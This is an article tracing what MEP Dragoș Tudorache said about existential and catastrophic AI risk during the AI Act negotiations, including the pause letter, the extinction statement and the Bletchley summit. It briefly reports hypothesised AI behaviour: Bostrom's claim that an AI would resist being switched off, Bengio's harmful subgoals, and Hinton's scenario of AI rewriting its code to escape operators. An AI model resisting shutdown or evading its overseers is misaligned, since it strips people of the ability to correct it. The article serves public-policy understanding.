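# Dragoș Tudorache on existential and catastrophic risk from advanced AI, 2023–2024

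## Who Tudorache is and what the dispute over AI risk was about

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian lawyer and liberal politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. He and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei steered the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, through Parliament. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, and Parliament passed it in March 2024. Between those dates, ChatGPT appeared, and researchers, company heads and politicians began to argue in public about whether AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. Tudorache was negotiating the law during this debate, and he spoke on the question in 2023 and 2024.

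An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, which is one way a catastrophe could happen. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, intrusive surveillance and manipulation.

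### Career and role

Tudorache began his career as a judge in 1997, according to the OECD's profile page *Dragoș Tudorache*. He was 22, he recalled in a May 2026 interview in Burcă's *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*. He left the court in Galați after three years because the work limited what he wanted to do. He spent the next five years in Kosovo, leading legal departments for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the United Nations. He then spent a long period at the European Commission, ending with the migration crisis. Between 2015 and 2017 he served in Dacian Cioloș's Romanian government, first as head of the prime minister's office and later as minister for communications and minister of the interior.

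His work on AI dates from his election to the European Parliament in 2019. He pushed for a special committee on artificial intelligence, chaired it, and then "pitched" to lead on the AI Act. He gave this account to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, at an event that Romanians of DC (2022) announced for 19 September 2022. CSIS published the transcript as *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*. He also told Allen that he did not know much about the technicalities of AI, so his later remarks about where the technology is heading are those of a lawyer who had listened to many experts. Since leaving Parliament he has returned to the Commission as diplomatic adviser to its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*.

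A rapporteur is the member who drafts Parliament's position on a bill and speaks for Parliament in the negotiations over it. Two committees shared the AI Act, so it had co-rapporteurs, Tudorache for the committee on civil liberties and Benifei for the one on the internal market. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow rapporteur", who coordinates that group's amendments and represents it in the talks. Tudorache told Allen that Parliament has "a carte blanche" to rewrite a Commission proposal if a majority of the groups supports the result.

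Del Monte (2025) explains in *Understanding trilogue* how Parliament binds its negotiators in trilogues, the closed meetings where it bargains with the Commission and with the Council, which represents the national governments. Parliament first adopts a mandate. The rapporteur leads the negotiating team, but a committee chair or vice-chair presides over it and the shadow rapporteurs sit on it. After each meeting, the team must report back to the committee. The committee and the full Parliament must then approve any provisional deal, and the Council must accept an identical text.

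In practice, these checks rarely stop anyone. Del Monte counts 187 negotiating mandates that committees adopted at first reading in the 2019–2024 term; members challenged 20 of them in plenary and overturned none. Members who amend a finished deal also risk reopening all of it. A rapporteur can therefore have considerable influence over the drafting and negotiations, but cannot decide the outcome alone. In 2022, for instance, Tudorache thought it was a mistake to leave enforcement to 27 national regulators and wanted a central European body, but he could only table an amendment. For the same reason, the text of the AI Act is poor evidence of his personal beliefs, and his own statements do not bind Benifei or the Parliament.

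### How he came to AI

In April 2024, a few weeks after the Parliament's vote, Tudorache spoke to MIT Technology Review at the end of a conference on AI and defence that he had hosted. He traced his interest in AI to 2015 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (Heikkilä, 2024, *A conversation with Dragoș Tudorache, the politician behind the AI Act*). Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI* also reports that the book made him see both the potential and the dangers of the technology, and that he arrived in Parliament in 2019 determined to work on AI regulation if the chance arose.

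Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2014 that people may build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. He argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. He concluded that people have to work out how to control such a machine before the first one exists, because they may not get a second chance.

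Bostrom's book may well have mattered to Tudorache, but this anecdote cannot establish that fear of superintelligence drove his work on the law. He told it nine years after the event, with the law passed and after a year in which extinction had been a respectable topic in Brussels. In September 2022, before that year began, Allen asked him in a CSIS interview how he had come to work on AI. He began with an article he had read as interior minister, about how AI would change societies and economies and turn governments into a sort of platform for delivering services. The two memories are compatible, since he became interior minister only in September 2016 and would have read the book first. In the interview of May 2026, he said the European debate as a whole had started with recruitment software that had learned old prejudices from its data and amplified them.

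### A law built on uses

The bill he took on tied a company's duties to what an AI system is used for, which was a different logic from Bostrom's. Tudorache described the scheme to Allen as a pyramid of risk.

Tudorache put 80 to 90 per cent of all AI in the lowest level, which would not be regulated. Allen assumed that the law would regulate a company that adapts general software for a camera system that checks factory parts for rust, and then sells it. Tudorache accepted the principle but said that in this example the software's maker, the company adapting it and the factory would all be unregulated, because such a system doesn't affect any individual's interests. The second level covers applications that need some transparency, such as deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings of real people. The third covers high-risk uses. Tudorache gave the example of a program that helps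 a bank judge its clients' credit risk, whose developer might discover that it was high-risk when testing it with a regulator. Developers of high-risk systems would have to document them, register them in a European database and explain to users how the algorithm works. The top level covers uses that Europeans "should simply not have", including subliminal techniques for manipulating people's behaviour.

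The pyramid ranks applications by their effect on individuals. Allen summed up the measure as risk to human rights and human safety, and Tudorache answered "Exactly." The capability of the underlying technology does not affect the ranking.

The scheme also determines who has legal duties. Tudorache said that someone who only writes the code has put nothing on the market and produced no effects, and is therefore "regulation free". If another company takes the code, trains it on data and gives it a purpose that the law lists as risky, that company has made what he called a "significant change" and takes on the liability.

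Ten weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the difficulty obvious to everybody. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model (called a "general-purpose AI model" in the final Act), which its developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The same model can suggest recipes, rank job applicants and write propaganda, so it has no obvious risk category. Under the logic of September 2022, the recipe service would have no duties and the recruitment firm would have heavy ones. The developer would have none, even though only the developer could inspect or repair the model, and any fault in it would reappear in every product built on it.

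Tudorache later described the problem in much the same way. In the One Decision podcast episode *Iran, Surprise UK Elections, AI* (23 May 2024), he said that foundation models "don't have a defined purpose" and so fit none of the Act's risk categories. The legislators had to write a separate regime for them, which became the Act's rules for general-purpose models. For anyone worried about loss of control, the original design had a larger gap, because the pyramid applied only once a system was sold or assigned a purpose, and a dangerous system might do its damage before then.

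### The dispute of 2023

Two short texts brought that worry into politics. The first was the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. When the letter became public a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The letter listed loss of control of civilisation among its dangers, along with propaganda and the automation of jobs. Its notes cite both Bostrom's book and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that is often invoked by critics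 concerned with AI's present harms.

The second text, *Statement on AI Risk*, was narrower. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

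Legislators usually regulate after an accident, which works because society survives it. The case for acting on extinction risk beforehand is that if people lose control of a system more capable than themselves, they may have no chance to write the rule afterwards. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised Bengio's account of how this could happen. He argued that AI systems should soon be able to pursue goals by acting in the real world, where until then they had mostly done so in games such as chess. A malicious person might give such a system a destructive goal, a well-meaning person might specify a goal badly, or the system might adopt intermediate goals that help with its task but do people too much harm. Later, competition among systems might favour selfish ones, as it does among animals. In the center's press release, director Dan Hendrycks wanted governments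 to confront both these dangers and nearer ones, and he recalled that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19.

This is a coherent account of how a disaster could occur, but it leaves open how likely one is. The extinction statement does not help answer that question because it contains no mechanism, estimate or remedy. Its signatures show that many well-informed people took the danger seriously, but they are far from proof of it.

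Opponents held that the whole subject drew attention away from systems already in use in hiring, health care and public administration. In *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), the Brussels think tank CEPS criticised longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be the first priority of policy. Policymakers normally discount future harms. At a rate r, a harm of size H that falls t years from now counts today as H/(1+r)^t, so at 3 per cent a harm a century away keeps about a twentieth of its weight. CEPS argues that longtermists in effect set the rate at zero. The countless people of the future then outweigh everyone alive, and preventing the worst imaginable outcome crowds out every other aim, including uses of AI that might reduce other threats to survival, such as climate change or the next pandemic.

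This is a reasonable criticism of longtermism, but it applies to Bengio's argument only if the danger is remote. CEPS places the danger "in the very far future", but Bengio did not. At the same 3 per cent discount rate, a catastrophe ten years away keeps about three quarters of its weight, and people can want to avoid it without caring about unborn generations. The main disagreement here is factual, about how soon such systems might exist and how probable the disaster is. CEPS rightly says that discounting should also reflect the chance that a harm never arrives, but it gives no figure for that chance either.

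The other charge concerns motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the cigarette makers who agreed in 1953 to answer every finding with a call for more research. He argues that AI companies use a newer method, exaggerating future dangers to make present ones look small. In the spring of 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act threatened profits. Executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had helped to design. Talk of extinction also helped the companies by suggesting that only the makers of such powerful systems could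 control them.

The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the result, and he himself doubts that there was a secret plan. The pause letter fits his theory badly because its signatories wanted new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm, which people trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to request. The extinction statement fits better because company heads could sign it without committing themselves to anything, though a self-serving warning may still be true.

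People who put present harms first thought the use-based pyramid was already the right kind of law, while those who feared loss of control thought it left out what mattered most. In April 2023, before the Parliament had finished its position, Tudorache and eleven other members responded to the pause letter with their own call for rules on very powerful AI.

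## 2023: the call for rules on very powerful AI and the replies to AI company leaders

Twelve members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* on 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the date on the pause letter. Parliament as a whole had not adopted a position, despite the title. According to The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), the bill was still in committee, where members hoped to agree on a common position by 26 April. The signatories were the people working on that position: Tudorache and Benifei, eight shadow rapporteurs, and two members responsible for the opinions of other committees. They belonged to five political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

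### What the twelve members asked for

The members wrote that their own bill, the AI Act, was "meant to cover specific high-risk use-cases" and that powerful general-purpose systems needed a complementary set of rules for both their development and their deployment. This was a change for Tudorache, who had told Allen in September 2022 that someone who only writes the code is "regulation free".

The signatories promised to put rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden, then the US president, to convene a global summit to agree on preliminary principles for the development, control and deployment of very powerful AI. They wanted the Trade and Technology Council, where EU and US officials coordinate policy, to settle a draft agenda at its next meeting. They asked democratic countries to think about systems of governance, oversight and support,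 and other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint and responsibility. The Hindu's report combined these last two requests, but the difference matters because the signatories did not ask democracies for restraint, even though American companies were building the most powerful models.

The requests to companies come closest to the subject of loss of control. The members wanted AI laboratories to act more responsibly, work harder to make their models safe and be more open with regulators. They also wanted laboratories to keep control over "the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building". This could mean that engineers must be able to direct and stop their systems, or only that a company should manage how its products develop. The members did not specify in the call which they meant. They also did not explain how a laboratory would demonstrate control, who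 would check, or what should happen if it failed.

Elsewhere they warned that inaction could widen "the gap between the development of AI and our ability to steer it". Here politicians are the ones in danger of losing control, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed its maker perfectly. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence of concern about runaway AI than it first appears.

The members shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", but did not specify which. A likely example of an alarmist statement is the letter's warning, quoted in The Hindu, that machines might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans, though this is a guess. The members agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention" (The Hindu printed "action" for "attention"). This is a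 generous reading, since the letter's title begins with "Pause" and someone can think that AI deserves political attention without wanting any laboratory to stop work.

Tudorache agreed with the core message of the pause letter, but saying only that would be quite misleading. He and his colleagues "took note" of the proposed moratorium without endorsing it or arguing against it, and they did not mention extinction.

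Tudorache's name heads the list of signatories, but the document does not show which phrases were his. Members from five groups had to accept every sentence, and loose wording such as "some of the concerns" allows people with different views to sign. Some of those differences appeared two months later in the plenary debate of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Axel Voss, a German conservative who had signed the call, complained that fear often lay behind the proposals in the bill. Marcel Kolaja, a signatory who sat with the Greens, wanted guarantees against spying and discrimination. The call is good evidence that Tudorache thought very powerful models needed their own rules and that he was willing to sign a request about control, but it does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

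### Altman's threat to leave Europe

On 24 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in London on a tour of Europe. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported that Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected to the "high risk" category, which, as then worded, might cover models such as GPT-4 and impose extra safety requirements on their developers. Altman said there were "technical limits to what's possible". OpenAI had already argued that general-purpose systems are not inherently high-risk. Tudorache could not easily dismiss this argument, since his own pyramid ranked systems by their use.

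Altman also said he had heard that the draft would "get pulled back". Reuters' *ChatGPT maker’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) quoted Tudorache as replying, "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon." He added that Parliament would be happy to invite Altman to voice his concerns and hear European lawmakers' views. Two people told Reuters that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

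Tudorache was milder than some of his colleagues. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had also signed the call, told Reuters that members should not let American companies blackmail them. Tudorache could speak with some authority about Parliament's draft, but his prediction was limited because the national governments still had to negotiate. Sergey Lagodinsky, another signatory, acknowledged that Altman might be pressing his case with individual countries. Lagodinsky expected some amendments but doubted that they would change the general direction.

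Tudorache defended the new provisions on generative AI, which would make companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. He said these related "mainly to transparency" and that he did not see why any company would shy away from it. That is a fair reply to a company that wants to keep its data secret, but Altman's complaint was about the duties that come with a high-risk label, and none of Tudorache's remarks in the Reuters report address those.

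The exchange was about the burden of regulation, and neither man mentioned catastrophe. Eight days earlier, Altman had told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licence. Licensing the few most powerful models is a different policy from treating general-purpose models as high-risk, so a person can honestly support the first and oppose the second. The extinction statement, which Altman signed, came out on 30 May, four days after Reuters published Tudorache's remarks, so Tudorache's words about dilution were not a reply to it.

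### After the extinction statement

No direct reply by Tudorache to the extinction statement is known, in English or Romanian. He spoke four times in plenary on 13 and 14 June, twice in the debate and twice around the vote, and did not mention extinction. He may have replied at a press conference or in a broadcast, and these short speeches in support of a bill don't show what he believed about extinction risk.

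He came closest in his opening speech on 13 June. He explained why the time was right to regulate, arguing that hoping for companies to regulate themselves would not protect citizens, and then mentioned "the digital giants out there fearing their own products". He used the executives' fear as a reason for legislation but did not say whether he shared it. He said foundation models had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and the duties he picked out for them concerned the content they generate and the copyrighted material in their training data.

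In his closing speech, Tudorache called for a global framework to address "the benefits and risks of AI", and for work with like-minded partners towards "the geopolitical objective of having AI alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals that people intend, but he meant countries agreeing on their rules. The next day, as the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023) records, he asked for a strong mandate and told members that 99.6 per cent of the media reports on the committee vote had been positive. After members voted, he announced that negotiations with the governments would start that night.

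Other speakers did raise the larger fears. Benifei opened the debate by noting the warnings about sentient algorithms driving humanity to extinction. He said these had often come from big technology companies frightened of their own creations, while Europe had worked on a response to existing risks. Another member quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat, then argued that people had produced nuclear weapons and genocide without AI and that the law should concentrate on intended uses. The commissioner Thierry Breton told the chamber that a pause was not the aim. By June, then, extinction was an ordinary topic in Parliament, and members could raise it and still favour a law about everyday applications.

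Benifei gave a fuller answer the following month, when Peter Vanham of Fortune asked him whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*). "The existential risks that Sam Altman speaks about are there," Benifei said, and people should neither underestimate them nor debate them too much. When Vanham pressed him, he said he did not welcome the debate if it distracted from what consumers face in real life: "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios."

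Benifei thus accepted that the risk exists and objected to the attention it was getting. His objection is strongest if attention is scarce, so that discussing extinction takes time away from problems such as biased recruitment software. It has some merit, since negotiators have limited time and their bill had attracted thousands of amendments. But Benifei had himself signed the April call for rules on very powerful models alongside the existing rules for high-risk uses, so he evidently thought one law could cover both. Fortune's headline presented his priorities as those of the whole regulation. The article does not quote Tudorache, and Benifei's answer does not show what Tudorache thought.

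### The summit at Bletchley Park

The UK hosted the global summit that took place that year. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in June on a visit to the White House, days after the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). The twelve members had addressed their request to von der Leyen and Biden, and there is no evidence that it influenced Sunak. The members had wanted the Trade and Technology Council to prepare the agenda. The council met in Sweden at the end of May, and DW reported that the Center for AI Safety had timed the extinction statement to coincide with that meeting.

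The British summit came fairly close to what the members had wanted in attendance and subject. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, listed von der Leyen, US Vice President Kamala Harris and representatives from China among the guests at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Biden did not come. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported that the United States and China both joined the declaration on AI safety. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Many also wanted present harms, such as disinformation and discrimination, to be treated with equal urgency.

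The summit's results were more modest than the governing principles in the April call. Countries agreed to develop public testing of AI "depending on their circumstances", and the companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Participants left more ambitious ideas for later summits. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law, and some wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. Others suggested that governments test models early in training, or that any AI in critical infrastructure have an infallible off-switch.

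The members had also called the involvement of the European Parliament and the US Congress "critical", because legislatures would have to turn any principles into regulation. The British government said its roughly 150 participants came from governments, industry, academia and civil society, and did not list legislators as a group. Governments and companies agreed on the testing plan, and no parliament had to approve it.

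Tudorache criticised British AI policy on the eve of the summit. On 26 October, Sunak had warned that in an extreme and unlikely case "humanity could lose control of AI completely", but had said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". ITPro Today quoted Tudorache as responding that it made no sense to say that you see a substantial risk from AI "and then you do nothing about it". He thought Sunak had begun to warn seriously about AI only after the open letter in March. Until then, he said, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel", in parliament as well as in government.

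In his point about doing nothing, Tudorache was accusing the British government of inconsistency for announcing a danger and then declining to legislate. That criticism would hold whether the risk was large or tiny, so it does not show that he himself expected people to lose control of AI. It went too far as a description of British policy, because Sunak had just announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, although he had not said whether companies would be legally required to submit them. Tudorache had a case if "nothing" meant no binding rules. Sunak could answer that governments should study a technology before they regulate it, which is sensible for most technologies but harder to defend for a danger that might leave no second chance.

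The remark about sleeping at the wheel was only partly fair. The EU had been working on its AI law for years, while Britain had no comparable bill. But the European Parliament's negotiators drafted their provisions on generative tools only weeks before the committee vote in May, according to Reuters, so they too wrote this part of the law after ChatGPT had surprised them.

### Altman's dismissal

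About two weeks after the summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and many employees threatened to resign. At the time, EU negotiators were arguing over how far companies should regulate themselves. Reuters reported in *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) that France, Germany and Italy had just agreed to support "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for generative models.

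Benifei told Reuters that the affair showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". He said rules for the most powerful models had to be enforceable. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, also called for strict rules and pointed to the dependence on a few influential companies. Benifei's argument is sound, because a new board or chief executive may not keep a company's promises, including those just made at Bletchley. It applies equally to the risk of extinction and to biased recruitment software. Reuters did not quote Tudorache, his co-rapporteur.

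## 2024: everyday risks and existential threats in his interviews

In June 2023 Tudorache mentioned AI executives' fear of their own products without saying whether he shared it. He answered that question in an episode of the One Decision podcast released on 23 May 2024, hosted by Julia Macfarlane and Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Parliament had passed the AI Act ten weeks earlier, so Tudorache no longer had to win votes for it.

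### Two kinds of risk

Tudorache said he had taken up the subject because he was concerned by "the smaller risks, the day to day risks" and by the bigger ones, "what many call the existential threats". He thought it was wrong to focus on only one kind of risk or to take "some sort of a binary approach". The published transcript opens with this answer and omits the question, so it is unclear whether he brought up existential threats himself.

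Tudorache distanced himself slightly from the term by saying "what many call", but he clearly counted these threats among his own reasons for concern. Unlike Benifei, he expressed no worry that discussing them might distract from present harms.

A regulator that cares about both kinds of risk still has to divide a limited budget between them. If it had a hundred inspectors, it could send ninety to check recruitment software or ninety to AI laboratories. To choose well, it needs to know how likely each harm is, how large it is, and how much each inspector would reduce it. The expected harm from a risk is its probability multiplied by its size, so a very large harm can still come second if it is unlikely enough. Tudorache compared only sizes ("smaller" and "bigger") and gave no probability for either kind of risk.

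A legislator can partly avoid the problem, since one law has room for rules on both. The people who enforce it cannot.

### Why he wanted binding rules

Tudorache then said that both kinds of risk have to be mitigated, and that policymakers can either leave this to companies, with their codes of conduct or "internal constitutions", or set binding rules. He said the EU chose rules because it believed that voluntary commitments and general principles "would not suffice", while other jurisdictions believed they were enough. "I'm not judging," he added. He had been more critical in October 2023, when he said Britain had been "asleep at the wheel".

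In October 2024, after leaving Parliament, Tudorache explained why he thought voluntary commitments would not suffice in an interview for business readers, published in Capgemini Research Institute's *Guiding AI to the Right Path* (2024). He said that most companies working with AI already had principles or codes of conduct, and that UNESCO, the OECD and the European Parliament had all issued guidelines, but that these had not been enough to deal with real risks such as discrimination.

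This argument from experience works well for discrimination, but it doesn't carry over to existential threats, because nobody has a record of past failures to learn from. The case for binding rules on those threats has to be that a company racing its rivals may drop a promise that slows it down, and that there may be no second chance. That is arguably a stronger case than the one Tudorache made, but the rules would be harder to write. A regulator can test whether recruitment software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but in 2024 experts had no agreed test for whether a laboratory might lose control of a model. A legislator could therefore order companies to assess that risk but could not easily say what would count as passing.

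The choice between law and voluntary commitments was also less stark than he made it sound on the podcast. In the Capgemini interview he said the Act itself uses self-assessment and codes of conduct, and he described the codes as a "nudge" towards self-restraint. The Act therefore leaves companies to do much of the checking themselves.

### What OpenAI asked for

Macfarlane worried about this, and said that powerful firms were in effect "marking their own homework". She said Altman had lobbied in 2023 to have OpenAI placed in a lower risk category, and had arguably succeeded. She quoted Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights as saying "they got what they asked for". Tudorache answered "Absolutely not" and challenged anyone, "including Sarah", to show him which part of the text was a win for the big technology companies. He said later that these companies had tried to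 avoid any duties and "did not win that battle no matter how hard they lobbied".

Chander and Tudorache were talking about different texts. Her remark, from Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, concerned the negotiating position Parliament adopted in June 2023, nine months before it passed the final law. Macfarlane also mistook the document Chander had reviewed for the AI Act; it was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022.

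In that paper OpenAI argued that GPT-3, which predates the model behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system "by itself", although others could put it to high-risk uses. The company wanted officials to scrap an amendment that would have classed generative systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for authentic human work. It also wanted lighter treatment for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Perrigo found that Parliament's June text did not contain the amendment. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, told him that legislators had added an exemption for systems that only aid human decisions, which "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the bill had changed substantially since.

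Chander was therefore right that OpenAI had got several things it wanted, at least in the June text. Tudorache's answer on the podcast didn't really address this. He said that legislators had "never said" foundation models belonged in one of the risk categories, and that OpenAI would carry the heavier of two sets of duties written specially for such models. But Perrigo reported that earlier drafts had suggested treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, so "never" is too strong. Tudorache's challenge to critics was also hard to meet, because a clause that lobbyists had kept out of the law wouldn't appear in its text.

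OpenAI's duties ended up lighter than the high-risk label would have brought, but heavier than in September 2022, the month of the white paper, when the scheme Tudorache described to Allen imposed no duties on a company like OpenAI. He already believed that risk lay in how AI was used, and he may not have learned this from OpenAI. The match between what the company requested and what Parliament adopted is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

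He had been more candid about lobbying in March 2024, when he said in a newspaper column that many of the companies' "process points" had entered the law because they were good arguments. This fits with his denial if a "win" means an undeserved favour, but not if he meant that lobbying had not affected the text. Chander also accused OpenAI of using the public benefits of AI to mask a financial interest, and she may well be right about the motive.

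Tudorache did not use the white paper, though it would have helped his case against voluntary commitments. In it, OpenAI described its safety measures, called its approach "industry-leading" and worried that the law might still treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Leufer summed this up as "trust us to self-regulate".

### His answer on loss of control

Near the end of the interview, Macfarlane brought up Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning that AI might outsmart people within a few years and then evolve beyond their control, for instance by writing code to modify itself. She asked Tudorache what kept him up at night. "Well, this is certainly one of them," he said. He admitted he knew less than Hinton about how these systems work, but he shared the concern and thought people did not have long to prepare.

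This is his clearest known statement about loss of control from 2023 or 2024. Macfarlane raised the scenario, so his answer is less telling than if he had brought it up himself, but he could have avoided the question. He had avoided an earlier one, about whether OpenAI should ever release Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a fifteen-second sample, by replying that he was not the regulator.

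He was less clear about what he feared. He described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point when an algorithm reaches a "level of consciousness" that makes it fundamentally different from today's, and added that some algorithms "already outthink us". In Parliament on 12 March, the day before the vote, he had defined it as any AI more intelligent than a human, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). Hinton's scenario requires superior abilities but not consciousness. A system could rewrite its own code and evade its operators without being conscious, and a conscious system might be harmless, so a government that watched for signs of consciousness could miss the danger.

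Tudorache told the hosts that regulation, including the AI Act, was "not yet equipped" for that moment, and that countries, China among them, would have to decide together what to do. He said he had made "exactly this" point in his final speech before the vote, but the two statements differ. In the speech he did say that people had to prepare for AGI, which would raise "ethical, moral, and yes, even existential questions". But he called the Act "a first answer to those questions", proposed linking the EU's new AI Office with its American and British equivalents, and did not mention China. He finished by saying that the regulation made him, as a parent, more confident about his children's future.

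He was even more confident when he closed the debate that afternoon. He asked whether the legislators had secured the law well enough for the future, given how fast the technology evolves, and answered "absolutely, yes". The next day, in *AI Act* (2024), a statement from his political group, Renew Europe, he said the Act had nudged AI in a direction "where humans are in control of technology".

His "Absolutely, yes" in March is hard to reconcile with his "not yet equipped" in May. The two are compatible if he had different kinds of change in mind. He explained one kind to Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali in *Meet the Europeans behind the world's first AI regulation*, a Euronews podcast episode from the same month. He said that a duty of transparency stays relevant however complex algorithms become, and that legislators had deliberately left the list of high-risk applications open so that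 others could add new ones. This helps when people find new uses for AI, whereas Hinton feared that people would no longer decide what AI does. Tudorache was also speaking as rapporteur on the eve of a vote in March, and probably made his law sound more complete than he thought it was. Even then, he had warned in his opening speech that governance would have to adapt to "quantum leaps".

Dearlove proposed that countries agree to build limits into very advanced systems, and compared the problem with the disarmament talks towards the end of the Cold War. Tudorache agreed. He imagined humanity choosing a technical point beyond which "we cannot allow the technology to pass", even though it could develop further. People might then confine the more powerful technology to a controlled environment, or forbid it altogether if they feared the consequences enough. He wanted leaders to start on this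 at the AI summits planned for South Korea and Paris.

This goes well beyond the call of April 2023, in which he and eleven colleagues only took note of the proposed moratorium. It still isn't support for the pause letter, because his limit would apply to a future technology. When Macfarlane said that many experts believed AI had already reached the critical point, he disagreed and observed that ChatGPT can give "very dumb answers". (The transcript also contains a remark that Elon Musk, who signed the letter, "was just trying to catch up". It appears under Macfarlane's name but reads like a reply to her, so it is unsafe to credit it to Tudorache.)

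His proposal lacks the provisions that make arms control work. He did not say how anyone would recognise the critical point, who would check that companies and states had stopped there, or what would happen to those that had not. Checking would be harder than counting missiles, because a trained model is a set of files that people can copy and hide. He did not claim to know how much time was left. He said it might be "one year or two years or three years or four years", mainly to stress that preparation could not wait.

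### What he told other audiences

Tudorache said much less about this to business audiences. In an interview for investor-relations staff, Governance Intelligence asked him why he had thought AI needed regulation. He called it a "deeply transformative technology you cannot leave unchecked", but said the risks lay in how people use it "in certain contexts". The rest was mostly practical advice for companies, such as checking whether they used AI in high-risk areas like recruitment. Companies that broke the rules could face heavy fines.

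On 5 June, two weeks after the podcast came out, he gave a keynote in the closing session of a conference of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. IAPP (2024) reported that two other speakers in the session were executives, Nick Clegg of Meta, who said that AI systems "don't know anything about the world", and Matt Brittin of Google, who thought the greatest risk was "missing the moment". Tudorache's reported remarks were about making the Act work. He said that its rules gave industry a sense of direction and that regulators and companies had a "joint responsibility" to prove the model. The report contains nothing from him about existential risk.

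He returned to CSIS in September 2024 for The AI Policy Podcast's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache* (2024). The published topic list covers the Act's timetable, innovation, the AI Office and AI's energy demand. Catastrophic risk is not on the list but could have come up in the seventeen minutes on the AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models.

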